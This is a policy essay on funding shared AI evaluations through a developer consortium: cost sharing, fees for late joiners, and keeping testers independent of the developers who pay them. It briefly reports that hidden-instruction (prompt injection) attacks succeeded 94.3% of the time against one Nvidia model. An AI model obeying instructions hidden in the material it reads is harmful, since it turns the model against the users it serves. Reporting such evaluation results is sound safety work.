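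Suppose a test set costs $5 million to build and is worth $2 million to each of five developers. If all five pay, each spends $1 million and comes out $1 million ahead. If one stopped paying but could still use the tests, it would gain the full $2 million. The other four would still want the tests at $1.25 million each. If another stopped, the remaining three would pay $1.67 million each. None of those three would stop, because the last two would not pay $2.5 million each for tests worth $2 million to them, and the tests would not be built. Free riding therefore need not end the consortium, but three members would be paying for tests that all five use, and they would probably resent it.

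Members can publish the method and retired questions, and charge for things that free riders can't copy, such as an official result on hidden questions, advice from the tester's staff, and a vote on the budget. If an outsider uses the published tests and fixes a flaw, the members benefit too.

Sharing results can also save money. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes developers, academics, auditors and journalists each paying to run the same tests on many of the same models, because they publish a single score without the underlying records. It claims that using each expensive run twice would save more than every method of shrinking tests combined. That looks overstated for tests of agents, since using each run twice would halve the cost and shrinking the test can save at least as much. But the two savings can be combined. No general method exists for shrinking tests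 in which an agent has to train other models, so reuse is the main way to save money on those.

Shared testing tools also save time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its tools cut testing from weeks to hours by running many attempts in parallel. Building such tools is a fixed cost that makes every later test cheaper.

### Small developers and late joiners

A small developer can join at a reduced rate without costing the other members money. In the example, B and C would spend $10 million on tests with or without A. If A paid only the $0.8 million for testing its own four releases, B and C would be no worse off, and the tester would have one more developer's models to compare. Members could waive the fixed share for any developer below a certain level of AI revenue. They should raise the share gradually above that level, because a sudden jump would give a growing company a reason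 to leave.

If late joiners pay nothing for past work, every developer does better by letting the others build the tests and joining afterwards. If late joiners have to repay a full share of everything the founders spent, few will join, and a competition authority might see the fee as a way to keep rivals out.

A reasonable compromise is to charge new members a share of what the tests are still worth. Suppose three members split the cost of an $8 million test library equally and expect to replace a quarter of it each year. A fourth developer that joins after one year pays a quarter of the remaining $6 million, or $1.5 million. If it joins after three years, it pays a quarter of $2 million, or $0.5 million. Its payment reduces the founders' next dues. The tester should set the rate at which the tests lose value before anyone applies, so that members can't adjust it for a particular rival.

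Newcomers also reduce existing members' future payments, which gives those members a financial reason to welcome them. If D joins A, B and C and needs the same $5 million of tests as B, the yearly Shapley shares become $0.5 million for A, $1.5 million each for B and D, and $6.5 million for C.

### Protecting the tester from its funders

Financial auditors get their fees from the companies they audit, so they face the same pressure to please as a tester funded by its members. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the US audit regulator's finding that the share of inspected audits with deficiencies rose to 40% in 2022. This shows that a formal requirement to hire an auditor is not enough to prevent deficient audits, though the figure is not evidence that payment caused the deficiencies, and the regulator does not choose all the audits it inspects at random.

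Evaluators that refuse payment still face this pressure. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work there, told Axios that since companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought that this led to short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests. A consortium therefore has to require its members to provide access as well as pay.

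Gray Swan pays for its own public assessments, and it published unflattering results about Nvidia even though the two had built tests together. According to UA.News, attackers who hid instructions in material a model was reading succeeded against an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time, the worst result of any model. This is mildly reassuring, but one bad result is weak evidence of independence. A company that pays for its own assessments has to earn the money elsewhere and can stop if the assessments become too expensive. If the developers it assesses are also its customers, it still depends on them.

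Three arrangements protect a tester better.

If members set the budget every year, a tester with a damaging report has a reason to delay it until the funding is approved. This problem arises less often with budgets that last several years. The Forum's 2024 membership terms required at least three years of financial support, which is a good minimum. Members could stagger their commitments so that only about a third come up for renewal in any year.

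The tester also needs a reserve. In the example, C pays $7.17 million of the $10 million under Shapley shares. If C left after a bad report, the tester would lose that income but save only the $5 million it spends on tests that C alone needs. A reserve of $2.17 million would let the tester serve A and B for a year without raising their dues. Shares by revenue would require a reserve of only $1 million, which is one argument for using them.

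**Pooled payment.** Members pay into one account, and someone who does not work for a developer decides how to spend it. The AI Safety Fund worked this way until the Frontier Model Forum took over running it from the Meridian Institute. The fund's second round chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and SecureBio among the recipients, and both also test OpenAI's models. Nothing suggests that the grants affected their findings, but these evaluators now depend on the developers' trade association for money and on a developer for access. The fund is also temporary, because the two rounds used about $9.2 million of its $12 million.

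The UK's Alignment Project keeps its funders further from the awards, which the UK AI Security Institute announces. Cummings (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the project, alongside Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and government institutes in Canada and Australia. The project pays for research, but a testing consortium could use the same arrangement if a government body were willing to hold the money.

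Developers who pool payment can still shop for a lenient tester unless someone else assigns one. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice can matter. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed payment, assignment and checking together, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone.

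Few evaluators can test frontier models, so a consortium may have only two or three to choose from for each kind of risk. The consortium could let a developer object to an evaluator over a stated conflict of interest, but not over cost or style. It could also rotate the person who leads each test and keep the rest of the team, who know how the model tends to behave.

Outsiders need a way to check all this. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes recording who pays each party in an audit, who hosts it and who can give it instructions, and checking the record against contracts and payments. It grades an audit's independence by its weakest part. By that standard, a tester with secure funding would still score badly if the developer could switch off its access. A consortium could publish such a record every year, listing each member's payments, gifts and investments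 in other members, and any other work its evaluators do for members.
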